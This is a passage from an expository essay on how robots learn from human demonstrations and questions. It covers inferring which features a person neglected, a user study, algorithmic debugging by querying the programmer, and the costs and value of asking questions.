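Suppose a cup's distance from a laptop varied so much that this variance is six times as likely if the person neglected the distance than if they attended to it. Suppose also that the cup's tilt varied so little that this variance is ten times as likely if the person attended to the tilt than if they neglected it. If all sets of neglected features are equally probable beforehand, the sets "neither", "laptop", "tilt" and "both" get relative weights of 1, 6, 0.1 and 0.6. The robot therefore assigns a 78% probability to the person having neglected only the laptop.

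High variance could also mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop. The robot therefore tells the person that it is unsure about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. It then assigns the new demonstrations high reliability for that feature and low reliability for the others, and does the reverse for the old demonstrations.

In simulations, people gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one of four features, then gave up to five more. Asking about the feature the method picked led to better rewards than asking about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions.

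| What the robot did before requesting demonstrations | Change in normalised reward | Mental and physical workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Showed the path it currently thought best | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Naming the feature improved the learned reward significantly more than either alternative (p < 0.001), but it did not significantly reduce the workload. Most of the gain came from telling the robot what the person had been thinking about. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal reliability, the change after naming the feature was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. One participant who preferred to see the path found it easier to make the smallest change to an existing movement, a natural way to make a local repair.

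The study tests the question but not the method for choosing it, because the robot always named the right feature. That method also requires several demonstrations, since a single push has no variance. A robot that has received only one push needs another way to decide what to ask.

### Tracing one wrong result

One wrong result can be enough for a learner to find its error if it can ask about its own steps. After "Not there", the robot's rule about laptops could be wrong, or the robot could have misjudged where the laptop was. Programmers face the same problem when a long calculation gives a wrong answer. *Algorithmic Program Diagnosis* (Shapiro, 1982) proposed a way to find the fault by questioning the programmer, and *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes how the method developed.

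The debugger repeats the calculation and arranges its results in a tree, with the wrong output at the top and each result above the ones it depended on. It then asks whether particular results are what the programmer expected. A step is faulty if its result is wrong even though everything it used was right. At least one such step always exists, because a path that starts at the wrong output and moves down through wrong results must end at one with only right results below it.

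Suppose the robot chose its spot because it judged that the laptop was 8 centimetres away and that 8 centimetres was far enough. It asks the person about each judgment, and the person confirms the distance but says it isn't far enough. The fault is in the robot's clearance rule, so it can leave its distance estimates alone. If the person had said the distance was wrong, the robot would have had a reason to check its camera before changing any rule.

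Shapiro's "divide and query" strategy limits the number of questions by asking about a result with roughly half of the remaining steps below it. Suppose a calculation has 16 steps in a row, numbered backward from the output. Step 6 is faulty, so the results of steps 1 to 6 are wrong and the rest are right.

| Question about step | Answer | Steps still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | right | 1 to 8 |
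| 5 | wrong | 5 to 8 |
| 7 | right | 5 and 6 |
| 6 | wrong | 6 |

Four questions are enough, while working upwards from step 16 would take 11. A row of 1,024 steps would need ten questions. But the saving depends on the shape of the tree. If the output draws directly on 15 separate results, each answer of "right" rules out only one of them, and it may take 15 questions to check them all.

The method finds the faulty rule but not its replacement. A robot that learns 8 centimetres is too close still has to find out whether 10 is far enough. The method also needs intermediate results that a person can judge. A robot that plans with explicit distances and rules has them, but a neural network that goes straight from camera images to movements may not.

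### Wrong reasons and unwanted questions

People can give a mistaken reason or a wrong answer, and a learner that trusts them will be misled more quickly. In the 16-step example, suppose the fault is in step 12 and the person wrongly accepts the result of step 9. The debugger rules out steps 9 to 16, gets truthful answers about steps 5, 7 and 8, and reports step 8 as faulty, though it works correctly.

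The harm a mistaken reason does depends on whether the learner can discard it. In the FLEX researchers' planned sequence, the person mistakenly thinks the bowl matters and says "Go near the bowl". The robot adds a feature for the bowl, which later pulls the coffee off course, until the person says to ignore the bowl and FLEX masks the feature. The algorithm from Dasgupta and colleagues can add conditions to a rule but never removes one. They expect it to reach the right answers even with a careless teacher, because it can treat a mislabelled case as its own group, but they leave open how many extra mistakes this would cause. ReCouPLe assumes that reasons are reliable. If someone gave colour as the reason when size was what mattered, its objective would push the reward to ignore size wherever the two differed.

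Answering questions also takes time and patience. Caballero and colleagues consider both how many questions there are and how hard each one is. One debugger, used on a compiler, produced a question more than 1,400 lines long. Later tools let programmers answer "I don't know" or declare whole parts of a program trustworthy. Even so, 35 years after Shapiro's proposal, the technique had not moved from universities into industry, mainly because the trees for real programs were too large.

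The stakes help determine when a question is worth its cost. Let $b$ again be the value of an acceptable action, $c$ the cost of an unacceptable one and $p$ the robot's probability that the action is acceptable. A truthful answer lets the robot act only when it should, which improves its expected result by

$$\min\left(p\,b,\;(1-p)\,c\right)$$

The first quantity is what the robot would lose by needlessly holding back, and the second is what it would lose by wrongly going ahead. With $p=0.7$ and $b=c=1$, the answer is worth 0.3. If the loss from a mistake is 9 instead, the answer is worth 0.7. CRAFT's robot asks when its probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, which matches this formula exactly if $b=c=1$ and the penalty for asking is 0.25.
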